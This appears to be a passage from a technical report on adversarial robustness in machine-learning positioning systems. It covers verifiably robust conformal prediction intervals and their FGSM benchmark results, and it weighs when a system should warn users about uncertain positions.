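With a larger $\lambda$, the attacker accepts less displacement to make the displayed circle smaller. Lemic and colleagues tested random noise, which made both the position and the error estimate worse, but they did not test this kind of attack.

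### Intervals that hold for every small perturbation

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose an operator checks a locator at 99 known points not used in its training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. An interval that extends the 90th error on each side of a new estimate will contain the true value at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the new measurement to come from the same conditions as the 99 checks, so it does not hold under attack.

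Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, restore the guarantee for perturbations up to a chosen budget. Their regression networks predict a lower value $\ell(x)$ and an upper value $u(x)$. Checking these against known answers gives a correction $q$, and the ordinary interval is

$$[\,\ell(x)-q,\;u(x)+q\,].$$

When an input arrives that may have been attacked, verification software calculates how low $\ell$ and how high $u$ could be for any input within the budget $\varepsilon$. The robust interval uses those extremes:

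$$\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x')-q,\;\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}u(x')+q\Big].$$

The robust interval always contains the interval that the genuine input would have produced, because the genuine input lies within the attack budget of the input received. For example, a network might place a phone between 10 and 14 metres along a corridor. With a correction of 1 metre at each end, the ordinary interval is 9 to 15 metres. If changes to the input within the budget could reduce the lower value to 7 and raise the upper value to 18, the robust interval is 6 to 19 metres.

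Jeary and colleagues tested the method on three regression tasks, in which a network predicts the total reward that simulated agents will collect from a given starting state. None involves positioning. They attacked the inputs with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With a per-input budget of 0.04, the results were:

| Task | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary width | Robust coverage | Robust width |
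|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 74.5% | 0.490 | 98.5% | 0.855 |
| Spread | 76.8% | 0.612 | 99.1% | 0.992 |
| Push | 84.1% | 0.652 | 96.1% | 0.800 |

The ordinary intervals hardly widened under attack, so a user would have seen no sign that they had become less reliable. The robust intervals were 23% to 74% wider than the ordinary ones. On the Adversary task with a budget of 0.01, coverage (the share of intervals that contained the true value) was 87.1% for ordinary intervals with a width of 0.480 and 92.8% for robust intervals with a width of 0.605.

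A second version of the method does the verification in advance by calculating the worst possible error for every known answer. New predictions then need no extra verification work, and the intervals were similar in width, but the operator has to repeat the calculation to change the budget.

These intervals could make the size of the circle on a positioning display reflect the actual uncertainty, at least for networks small enough to verify. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a method based on random smoothing that needs less computation, and its guarantee applies to regression without modification. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists several other methods, including one that also covers poisoned training data.

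Robust prediction intervals fall far short of the integrity aviation requires. Like other calibrated ranges, they are reliable only on average, which an attacker can exploit. A 90% hit rate allows 1 miss in 10. To reduce that to 1 in 10 million, the operator would need about 10 million measurements with known positions, because with fewer, the method can only return an unlimited interval. Like a certified radius, the guarantee covers only perturbations within the budget.

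### Should the system warn more often or less often?

A warning is worth giving if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the harm that a warning prevents during an attack, and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. The system should warn when

$$pL>(1-p)\,C.$$

If attacks are so rare that only 1% of alarms are real, as in the earlier base-rate example, the harm prevented by a real alarm has to be more than 99 times the harm caused by a false one to justify the alarms. Stopping a robot that works beside people could meet that condition, but interrupting someone looking for a shop would not.

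A false alarm also affects how users respond to later warnings. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) cites earlier findings that both false alarms and missed events reduce trust in automation. In positioning, users may notice false alarms more often than missed events. A user who receives a warning and then finds the dot in the right place will count the warning as false, but a user who receives no warning may never learn that the position was 5 metres off. Even a correct warning about a 5-metre error can look false to someone who can't measure the error. A company that judged its warnings only by users' trust ratings would therefore tend to warn too rarely.

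The argument for telling users is that they have information the software lacks. A message such as "Position uncertain: check the street name" could prompt the comparison that alerted two of Zeng's drivers. Users who know about a problem can also slow down or ask for help. If they later discover that the operator knew and kept quiet, they may see the silence as a choice rather than an error, and the experiment with the human and robot partners suggests that trust lost this way is harder to repair.

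However, a backup source can often solve the problem without involving the user. A phone whose motion sensors contradict a Wi-Fi position can continue from the last good position. Telling the user about every switch would create many warnings that require no action, and Payre's study shows that an alarming message can lead drivers to take over from a working system. Attackers could also use public warnings to learn which perturbations the detector catches. But silence is justified only while the backup is accurate enough, and errors in motion tracking grow over time.

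A reasonable rule is to base the response on the user's task. If an independent backup keeps the error within the limit for that task, the system can switch to it without alerting the user, record the event and enlarge the circle to match the backup's accuracy. Otherwise, the system should warn the user and give them something specific to check. Where acting on a false position would be worse than having none, as with the factory robot, the system should withhold the position and stop.

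A warning should report only what the system has detected. A detector that finds a conflict between two sources usually can't distinguish an attack from a moved access point or a faulty sensor, so "Wi-Fi and motion sensor readings don't match" is more accurate than "You are under attack". Operators can tell users about an attack once an investigation has confirmed it.
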